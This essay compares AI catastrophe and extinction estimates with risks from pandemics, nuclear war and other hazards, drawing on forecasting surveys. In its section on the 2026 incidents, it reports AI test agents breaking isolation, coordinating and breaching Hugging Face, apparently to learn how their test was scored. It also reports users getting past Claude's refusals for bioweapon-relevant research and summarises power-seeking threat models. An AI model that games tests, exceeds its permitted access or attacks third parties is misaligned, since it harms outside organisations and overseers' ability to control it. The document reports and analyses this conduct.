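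*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says that AI amplifies existing expertise. A Romanian report that quotes her, Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, says experts see organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff as a more immediate risk than novices.

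In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described five cases, one involving bird flu, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the activity, but Gounder points out that no law required it to. Digi24 reports that some of the users had found ways around the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics, so the cases show that capable scientists want this kind of help, but not that any of these scientists was building a weapon.

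### What forecasters expect

Many steps separate a successful experiment from an epidemic, and nobody can run a trial of them. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead asked experts and people with good forecasting records to estimate the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI could bring the risk almost back to 0.3%, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

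The institute also tested how well such people understood what AI could do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were the least accurate, expecting 40%, while the superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records, expected 16%.

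Learning the result changed their view of the danger only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in novices' success only about doubled their original estimate, presumably because an attacker has to overcome many other obstacles. The estimates also covered outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

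*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk from lone attackers, assuming that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 deaths divided by the 0.85-point rise, or 0.0085). An online summary of the paper gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths, which implies 2 million deaths per epidemic. Both versions describe their estimates as highly uncertain.

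Twelve thousand deaths a year would be about a fiftieth as many as malaria causes now, and an epidemic that killed 1.4 million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. These estimates support treating AI misuse as a serious threat to public health, but they are poor evidence of extinction risk. However, an average can hide a small chance of something much worse. Smith imagines a terrorist who uses AI to design many viruses and take over automated laboratories to make them. He says he isn't an expert in biology and doesn't know whether this is possible.

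### Weak AI in critical systems

AI can also cause mass death when nobody wants it to. Richards and colleagues worry about a flawed nuclear strike system, which they compare to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. That machine sets off its bombs automatically when certain conditions are met.

The danger depends on how much authority people give the system. Suppose a warning system makes one assessment a day and wrongly reports an attack once in every 10,000. Over 20 years it makes 7,300 assessments, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰, or about 52%. If an officer checks each alarm and catches 99 out of 100 false ones, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 0.7%. Letting the system launch missiles without that check would raise the chance to about 52%, even though the software would be no more intelligent.

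A human check of this kind mattered in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A good AI system might produce fewer false alarms than the Soviet one. But officers who had seen it be right for years might stop questioning it, and they would then catch far fewer than 99 out of 100 errors.

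Smith describes a slower failure in the food supply. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write most of that software soon. If the software stopped working after people had lost the skill to repair it, food could run out within weeks. He cites an experiment by Anthropic in which developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about the code they had just written. But he doesn't rank this among the most serious risks, because several companies make AI and people could probably use one company's system to repair the damage done by another's.

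A faulty program has the same limits as other unintelligent threats, and RAND's team thought that some people would probably survive even a full nuclear war. The possibility of such a failure is therefore strong evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that it could cause extinction.

### AI as a cause of war and weak government

AI might also make other dangers more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it would not be such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

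They argue that war becomes more likely when governments see AI as the basis of future power. Each government fears that a rival will get ahead, so it puts less effort into safety, cooperates less and invests in autonomous weapons. This also leaves less money and attention for other dangers. The fear can have these effects even if AI turns out to matter less than the governments think.

AI could also weaken governments or make them too strong. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to a 2021 dispute in which Australia wanted technology companies to pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that can't control such companies may also struggle to control what they do with AI. Surveillance systems, by contrast, give governments more power over their citizens. A permanent dictatorship might be an existential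 catastrophe even if it killed very few people.

To see how a risk factor adds to the total, suppose there is a 10% chance of a great-power war this century and one such war in 50 would lead to an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from war is then 0.2%. If rivalry over AI raised the chance of war to 15%, that risk would rise to 0.3%, an increase of 0.1 percentage points even if every AI system followed its instructions.

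Those figures are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't offer real ones. They call their claim a hypothesis and deliberately say little about AI's benefits. AI might also help governments to monitor treaties or recognise a false alarm, so it could make war more or less likely overall. A critic can add that economic crises and bad leaders are risk factors too. Showing that AI could contribute to a catastrophe isn't enough to give it priority over them, because its priority depends on how much it contributes and how easily people could reduce its effect.

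### What the 2026 incidents change

In their 2023 essay, Richards and colleagues asked what it would take for extinction by a rogue AI to stop being "a purely hypothetical threat". Since then, AI systems have acted against outside organisations without permission. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

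These incidents show that AI that isn't superintelligent can coordinate and attack a third party without anyone telling it to. They also weaken the argument that people will have plenty of chances to notice and intervene. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

Extinction from AI is still hypothetical. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from wanting to harm people. They broke into computers but had no control over factories or weapons, and people stopped them. In biology, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen by itself. The incidents are good evidence that AI developers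 can temporarily lose control of their systems, but we can learn little from them about whether such a loss could become permanent.

### Where to count a pandemic that AI made possible

If someone uses AI to start a pandemic, the deaths could count as harm from AI or as harm from pandemics. Suppose, in line with the expert forecasts, that the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% without advanced AI and 1.5% with it. A list of dangers might put 1.5% under pandemics and the extra 1.2% under AI. Anyone who added the two would get 2.7%, almost twice the real risk. Counting the 1.2% under only one heading would correct the total, and either heading would do, because these extra epidemics require both the AI and the virus.

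Researchers face the same problem when they divide AI risk into types. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They acknowledge that an AI-assisted bioweapon fits two of their categories, one for weapons and cyberattacks and the other for dangerous AI capabilities. Adding the experts' figures for the two would therefore count some deaths twice.

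*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay contest entry, assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070. It estimates a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AI and a 6% chance from other AI-related causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. To avoid double counting, it classifies a nuclear war as loss of control if, for example, the war happens because a misaligned AI made public debate worse. Classifying such cases differently would change the split but not the total of 11.7%.

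Those estimates are mostly guesses, but they suggest that about half of the existential risk from AI might not involve losing control of it. In the model, about 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes are permanent, compared with 36% of the others. So even people who worry a great deal about misuse may think an AI with its own goals would be worse.

It would be better to divide the money according to what each measure would prevent. If screening DNA orders halved the chance of every human-caused epidemic, it would cut the 1.5% risk by 0.75 percentage points. An AI safeguard that prevented half of the extra epidemics would cut it by 0.6 points. Doing both would leave a risk of 0.45%, a cut of 1.05 points rather than 1.35. Each measure removes less risk once the other is in place, which matters because a ranking should compare what the next unit of money would achieve.

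People who want to prioritise AI more can point out that, in the experts' forecast, advanced AI makes these epidemics five times as likely. A few companies control the most capable models, so changing what those companies do could reduce the risk from very many users. The same work may also help prevent cyberattacks and other kinds of misuse. If AI makes several dangers worse, assessing each one separately will understate the value of work on AI.

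The case for biosecurity is that many of its defences work wherever a pathogen comes from. The Belfer Center recommends better screening of DNA orders and more monitoring of wastewater. Both measures would still work against someone whose AI had no safeguards, or who didn't use AI at all. Wastewater monitoring can also detect a natural outbreak, which no restriction on chatbots would prevent. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra recommends several layers of protection, since AI can help both medical researchers and people who want to make weapons.

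Some spending could reasonably count as either AI safety or pandemic preparedness. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly computing and access to AI models. According to a government announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, its first projects will try to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development. Counting the lab under both categories would overstate total spending by up to £300 million.

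For biological attacks, the argument for biosecurity seems stronger, because the same money also protects people from natural disease. AI makes that spending more urgent, and the risk of such attacks is another reason to restrict the most dangerous uses of AI models. But these arguments don't automatically support research on how to control a superintelligence, because screening DNA orders doesn't give an AI better goals, and a terrorist could still use a different AI even if one had good goals.

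## How probable each catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

People estimate the chance of an asteroid strike and the chance of an AI takeover in very different ways, even though a table can list the two figures side by side. Researchers can count past events, model how a disaster would unfold, or ask knowledgeable people what they think. Most estimates of catastrophe combine these methods, and they rely more on judgement when nothing similar has ever happened.

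### Counts, models and judgement

The probability of an asteroid catastrophe is the easiest to estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks because a purely physical system allows this kind of calculation. If asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth once every 6 million years, the chance of such a strike in any century is about 1 in 60,000.

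Enormous epidemics are too rare for their probability to be estimated reliably from past frequency. The Black Death is probably the only epidemic of the past thousand years that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a few years. One such event in 1,000 years would imply about a 7.5% chance of another between 2022 and 2100. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of a natural epidemic on that scale at only 1%. They had good reason to go lower, since medieval doctors had no vaccines or antibiotics and didn't know about germs. But nobody can work out from the historical count how much to subtract for medicine or add for air travel, so lowering the estimate from 7.5% to 1% is mostly a matter of judgement.

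There is even less evidence on how often nuclear war happens. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the chance of such use were 3.6% a year, the chance of none in 81 years would be only 5%, so a rate that high is unlikely. But the chance of none would be 44% at a rate of 1% a year and 99% at 0.01% a year, so the record is a poor guide to which of these lower rates is right. The chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity also depends on how many warheads the two sides would fire and how badly the smoke would damage harvests, both of which have to be judged.

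Scientists have good models of how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. They have no comparable models of how many people would die if harvests failed and governments collapsed, so estimates of the probability of extinction from climate change also depend heavily on judgement.

With AI there are no past catastrophes to count, and the models mostly organise judgements into steps. Carlsmith's 2022 report is the best-known example. He estimated how likely each of these steps was by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

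- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation: 65%.
- People have strong incentives to build and use such systems: 80%.
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.

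Multiplying these gives about 14%. Further steps brought Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe down to 5%, according to a list of estimates in a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. He later raised it to more than 10%. The multiplication makes his reasoning easy to inspect, but every number in it is his own judgement.

### The estimates side by side

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates that cover many dangers at once. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction, over the next hundred years.

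In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions over several months. They refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good reasoning. Because forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked, the institute also rewarded people for accurately predicting what the other forecasters would say. Its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so it asked about pathogens in a single survey after the tournament, and participants discussed those forecasts less.

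*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, by far the largest group here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a newer panel's answers about AI catastrophes, collected in May and June 2026. The panel considered both slow progress, in which AI remains merely a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

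All the group figures below are medians.

| Who and when | Question | AI | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic | Nuclear war | Climate change | Other natural hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.074% | – | 0.0043% |
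| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | – | 0.05% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | – | – | – | – | – |
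| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% | – | – | – | – | – |

The ranking of the dangers depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures shows roughly how often they expected a catastrophe to kill nearly everyone: about 18% of the time for AI, 2% for nuclear war, 1% for engineered pandemics and 0.2% for natural ones. We would expect this pattern if a threat that can plan has its greatest advantage in reaching the last survivors,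 but the figures are evidence only of what the forecasters believed.

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, but Ord's figure is 26 times theirs for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered pandemics. His wider definition and longer period may explain part of these differences. Still, anyone who distrusts the AI figures because they vary so much has at least as much reason to distrust the figures for engineered pandemics.

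The superforecasters' answers are also old, since they stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey the institute asked participants to assume that people would develop artificial general intelligence by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So some of the disagreement was about whether such AI would be developed by 2070, but a sixfold gap remained when both groups assumed that it would.

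Four years of rapid progress don't seem to have made experts more pessimistic. The 2026 panel gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the rapid-progress scenario, slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. However, the two surveys asked different people, and only 30 experts answered in 2022.

The 2026 panel also estimated the risk of catastrophe from all causes. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI accounts for only about 30% of the total risk. Either way, other dangers seem to contribute roughly 5 percentage points, although medians can't be subtracted exactly. On these figures, whether AI is the century's greatest catastrophic danger depends mainly on how fast it improves.

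Forecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Most expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which would need a superintelligence. Some forecasters wrote that such events would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

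Individual estimates vary even more. People in the field use "p(doom)" for the chance that AI causes a disaster on this scale, though some mean extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed figures of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from Yampolskiy. Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20%, but he says anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

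### Whether the AI figures mean anything

Pinker would agree with Hinton. He says a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence", since nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. He thinks such estimates tend to be too high, because frightening events come easily to mind and commentators who spread fear seem more responsible than those who stay calm.

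He doesn't think past data solve the problem either. Wars, for example, have a fat tail, which means that extremely deadly ones are rare but not astronomically so. There have been very few such wars, and they don't fall on a smooth curve, so nobody can work out from them the chance of one much worse than any so far.

But this argument also counts against precise estimates for nuclear war, which Pinker considers a real threat that deserves immense effort. He could answer that nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, so nobody doubts that they could kill millions. That is a good reason to be more confident about how the catastrophe would happen, but it doesn't show how likely a nuclear war is. Pinker evidently doesn't think governments should wait for a reliable probability before trying to prevent one.

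Steven Pinker objected to long chains of reasoning about AI in a 2023 dialogue, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, saying that each doubtful assumption "exponentiates our ignorance". In Carlsmith's calculation, for example, lowering each of his four figures by a fifth would reduce the result from 14% to 5.5%, and raising each by a fifth would increase it to 28%. Errors of this size can therefore produce answers that differ about fivefold. However, they can make the result too low as well as too high, and adding another necessary step always lowers the final probability. To show that the result is too high, a critic has to show that Carlsmith overestimated the probability of particular steps.

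Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that no method supports AI extinction estimates well enough to guide government policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but nobody has a set of cases similar to extinction by AI. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Some models assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, but even if that were right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the AI.

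The estimate must then rest on judgement, and judgements in the 2022 tournament were very far apart. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it was barely distinguishable from zero on a graph. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons for the forecasts and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

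Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which can sometimes justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain an estimate, doesn't help with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, that forecaster makes a mistake only once in a hundred forecasts, and each mistake barely affects the score. It would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

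This proves less than it may seem to, because a test that used only rare events would expose the bias much sooner. Suppose the second forecaster gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, when each really had a one-in-a-million chance. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events would happen, and the chance of none happening would be only 5%. So we can find out who overestimates the chances of ordinary rare events, but we would still have to guess whether people who judge those well also judge AI well.

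In the tournament, the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, a possible sign of skill, gave lower figures for extinction by AI. The median was 0.24% for the experts in this group and 0.088% for the superforecasters, but the group included only five experts. Superforecasters also did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

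The estimates may depend as much on who is asked as on how they reason. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who already worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to how the survey framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the researchers randomly assigned people different versions of the question, and every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. One odd phrase therefore probably didn't cause the result, but all the versions could share a bias, or worried people could have been more likely to respond.

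The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*. He argues that several well-known estimates, including some of Ord's, are far higher than the published evidence justifies. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he criticises the idea that AI will improve itself so quickly that it soon leaves humans far behind. He argues that improvements usually become harder to find after the easy ones have been made, and that one slow step can hold up all the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this as perhaps one of the strongest criticisms available, although they take the danger seriously.

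If Thorstad is right, people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence should lower their estimates of AI risk considerably, though those who expect companies and governments to hand over control gradually have less reason to. Thorstad has also criticised estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics, so accepting all his arguments would lower several figures in the table and might leave AI's ranking unchanged.

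A low estimate needs justification too. One critic asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that humans cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to imagine before modern medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor say they will argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty about AI should make them less confident of that claim too.

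Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, points out that people often have to act on rough probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. He discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the rate at about 1 in 100. Neither group had many flights to go on, but the engineers were much closer to the shuttle programme's eventual record of 2 missions lost out of 135.

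So expert judgement can be valuable without much data. But the shuttle engineers had designed the parts and inspected them after earlier flights, and nobody has examined a superintelligence. The engineers' success is a reason to listen to people who work closely with a technology, but a weaker reason to believe their predictions about a version that doesn't exist yet.

### Correcting a noisy estimate

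People can still use an unreliable estimate by combining it with a prior, the probability they thought reasonable before they saw the estimate, and giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Estimates of AI risk differ by factors of ten or more, so base-10 logarithms are easier to work with. On this scale, 10% is −1, 1% is −2 and 0.01% is −4. A spread of 1 means a figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a spread of 2 means a factor of a hundred.

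The usual weight for each figure is 1 divided by the square of its spread. Suppose someone's prior is 0.01%, or −4, with a spread of 1, and an expert then gives an estimate of 10%, or −1, with a spread of 2. The prior has a weight of 1 and the estimate has a weight of ¼, so the weighted mean is:

[(−4 × 1) + (−1 × ¼)] / (1 + ¼) = −3.4

This is a probability of about 0.04%. If the expert's estimate were as reliable as the prior, with a spread of 1, the weighted mean would be −2.5, or about 0.3%.

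The result depends heavily on the starting point. In every row below, the expert's estimate is 10% and the prior has a spread of 1.

| Prior | Result if the estimate's spread is 2 | Result if the estimate's spread is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (−6) | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% (−4) | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 1% (−2) | 1.6% | 3.2% |

When the expert is very unreliable, a prior ten times as high makes the corrected estimate about six times as high, whereas an expert estimate ten times as high raises it by only about 60%. Two people with different priors can therefore correct the same expert's estimate for noise and reach 0.001% and 1.6%.

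No choice of prior is neutral, because it depends on which cases are considered similar to AI, the problem Narayanan and Kapoor raise. Someone who sees AI as one more hazard may find 0.01% reasonable, since it matches Ord's estimate for all natural hazards combined. But humanity's long survival limits only the risk from dangers that our ancestors also faced. Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons, or with the arrival of humans among large land animals, will start with a higher figure.

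The same correction also narrows the gap between the estimated risks. Ord estimates that AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe. If both estimates have a spread of 2 and both start from a prior of 0.01%, they shrink to about 0.04% for AI and 0.03% for an engineered pandemic. AI is still the more likely cause, but a slightly lower prior for AI would reverse the order.

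The 0.04% estimate is a median. The correction leaves enough uncertainty for the true probability to be about eight times higher or lower, and the high possibilities raise the average much more than the low ones reduce it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 0.3%. Comparing expected losses requires the average, because expected loss is probability multiplied by harm. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest, that averages are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and they are misleading about which kind of world we probably live in.

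### Pascal's wager and the low bar

When probabilities are this uncertain, one option is to set priorities by the size of the possible disaster. Richards and colleagues call this an AI version of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because belief requires little of them and might save them from eternal damnation. Similarly, if we treat extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes the expected harm infinite, so extinction always outranks ordinary dangers.

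Richards and colleagues add that people who truly accepted this wager would want to stop all AI research and perhaps bomb data centres. Most AI researchers don't want this, which Richards and colleagues take as a sign that researchers consider extinction by AI a remote possibility. But a researcher might think the risk is 5% and keep working because AI could also cure diseases, or because other people would build it anyway.

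If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, expected loss can't be used to rank the risks that could cause it. An asteroid could end humanity, so it would have the same infinite expected loss as AI, however much less likely it was. Pascal's wager has a similar problem. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blog post, points out that many religions promise eternal bliss, so Pascal's argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

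The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on infinite stakes, as Pascal's wager does. A 1% chance of everyone alive being killed would mean an expected loss of about 80 million deaths, without counting future generations. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be wrong about the number, but they aren't relying on an infinite payoff to make up for a tiny probability.

Price proposes a more moderate rule, which he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests a rough comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights. He says we might treat that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity.

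This number shows both the appeal of the rule and the difficulty with it. An AI that killed everyone would kill about 40 million times as many people as the crash of an airliner carrying 200. If the acceptable risk fell in proportion, a risk of 1 in 400 trillion would be too high, and almost any new technology would fail the test. Price is aware of the objection that someone can always demand action by inventing a big enough disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He replies that people have to rely on experts to filter out such claims, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair answer as long as those probabilities deserve some trust.

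Price also uses the rule to decide who bears the burden of proof. A criminal court places it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person does so much harm. An emergency room treats possible heart attacks as real, despite many false alarms, because missing a real one could kill the patient. Price thinks AI risk is like the possible heart attack, so those who want to set it aside need a much stronger case than those who want to take it seriously. Rendall and colleagues agree that it would be foolish to ignore the concern even if it is probably unfounded.

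Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government that limits people's freedom has to justify doing so with reasons the public can examine, and that a guess about extinction isn't enough. False alarms can also do terrible damage. Pinker gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

The burden of proof should depend on the proposed action. Paying a few hundred people to study how AI systems might escape control costs little if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so Price's low standard of proof seems right for that. Banning a technology would deprive people of its benefits, and starting a war over it could kill them, so those measures need far better evidence.

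None of these writers gives an exact probability at which AI should become a priority, but their arguments suggest that they disagree about probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1%. At 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is 800 deaths, and Price's comparison with aviation gives little reason for concern below that probability. At 1% or more, Richards and colleagues would have trouble calling AI an unlikely danger like an asteroid, which is one of their main reasons for ranking it below pandemics and nuclear war. At 1 in 10,000, which is within the disputed range, Price would insist on taking the risk seriously, while Richards and colleagues would support some research but direct most effort elsewhere.

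The noise-corrected figure of 0.04% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are in that disputed range. The AI experts' 3% and Ord's 10% are above it. But even a firm probability wouldn't settle how much to spend, because the break-even point also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

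## Whether concern about AI takes attention and money from other dangers

Putting AI first matters less if it takes nothing from other causes, but critics think it takes a good deal from them. Pinker says that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety" and that exotic dangers use it up. He thinks people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, so someone who can picture a robot uprising as vividly as a nuclear war may worry about both equally.

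He also fears that a long list of possible catastrophes makes people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. But the survey doesn't show that the expectation caused this attitude, and warnings about climate change could have the same effect as warnings about AI.

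Richards and colleagues put more weight on institutions. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and academics can't study every danger at once. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up concentrating on one subject. Richards and colleagues expect a global priority on AI extinction to draw effort away from AI's present harms, such as surveillance and biased decisions, and from dangers outside AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They add that rules written for one danger can make another harder to deal with. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

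A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, mainly about AI's present harms, argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Price replied that society can care about both present and future harms. He granted that time and money are finite, but thought this favoured dealing with the two together, since good regulation of AI has to cover both. This is a good answer to *Nature*, because both kinds of harm involve the same companies and often the same systems. It is a weaker answer to Pinker, because inspecting AI models doesn't help with arms control.

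### Whether talk of extinction hides AI's present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation
- it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks
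- it leads politicians to write laws for future AI

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI is doing now.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. AI executives are prominent in the debate about AI risk, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their own industries, and they usually played the risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

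They conclude that the argument's causal claims are largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, cleaning biased text out of training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover. They make a stronger case that critics haven't proved distraction than that there is none. Nobody knows which laws California would have passed if no one had mentioned extinction. The California example is also out of date, since Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic AI risk in 2025, though he also signed one on companion chatbots that autumn. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI.

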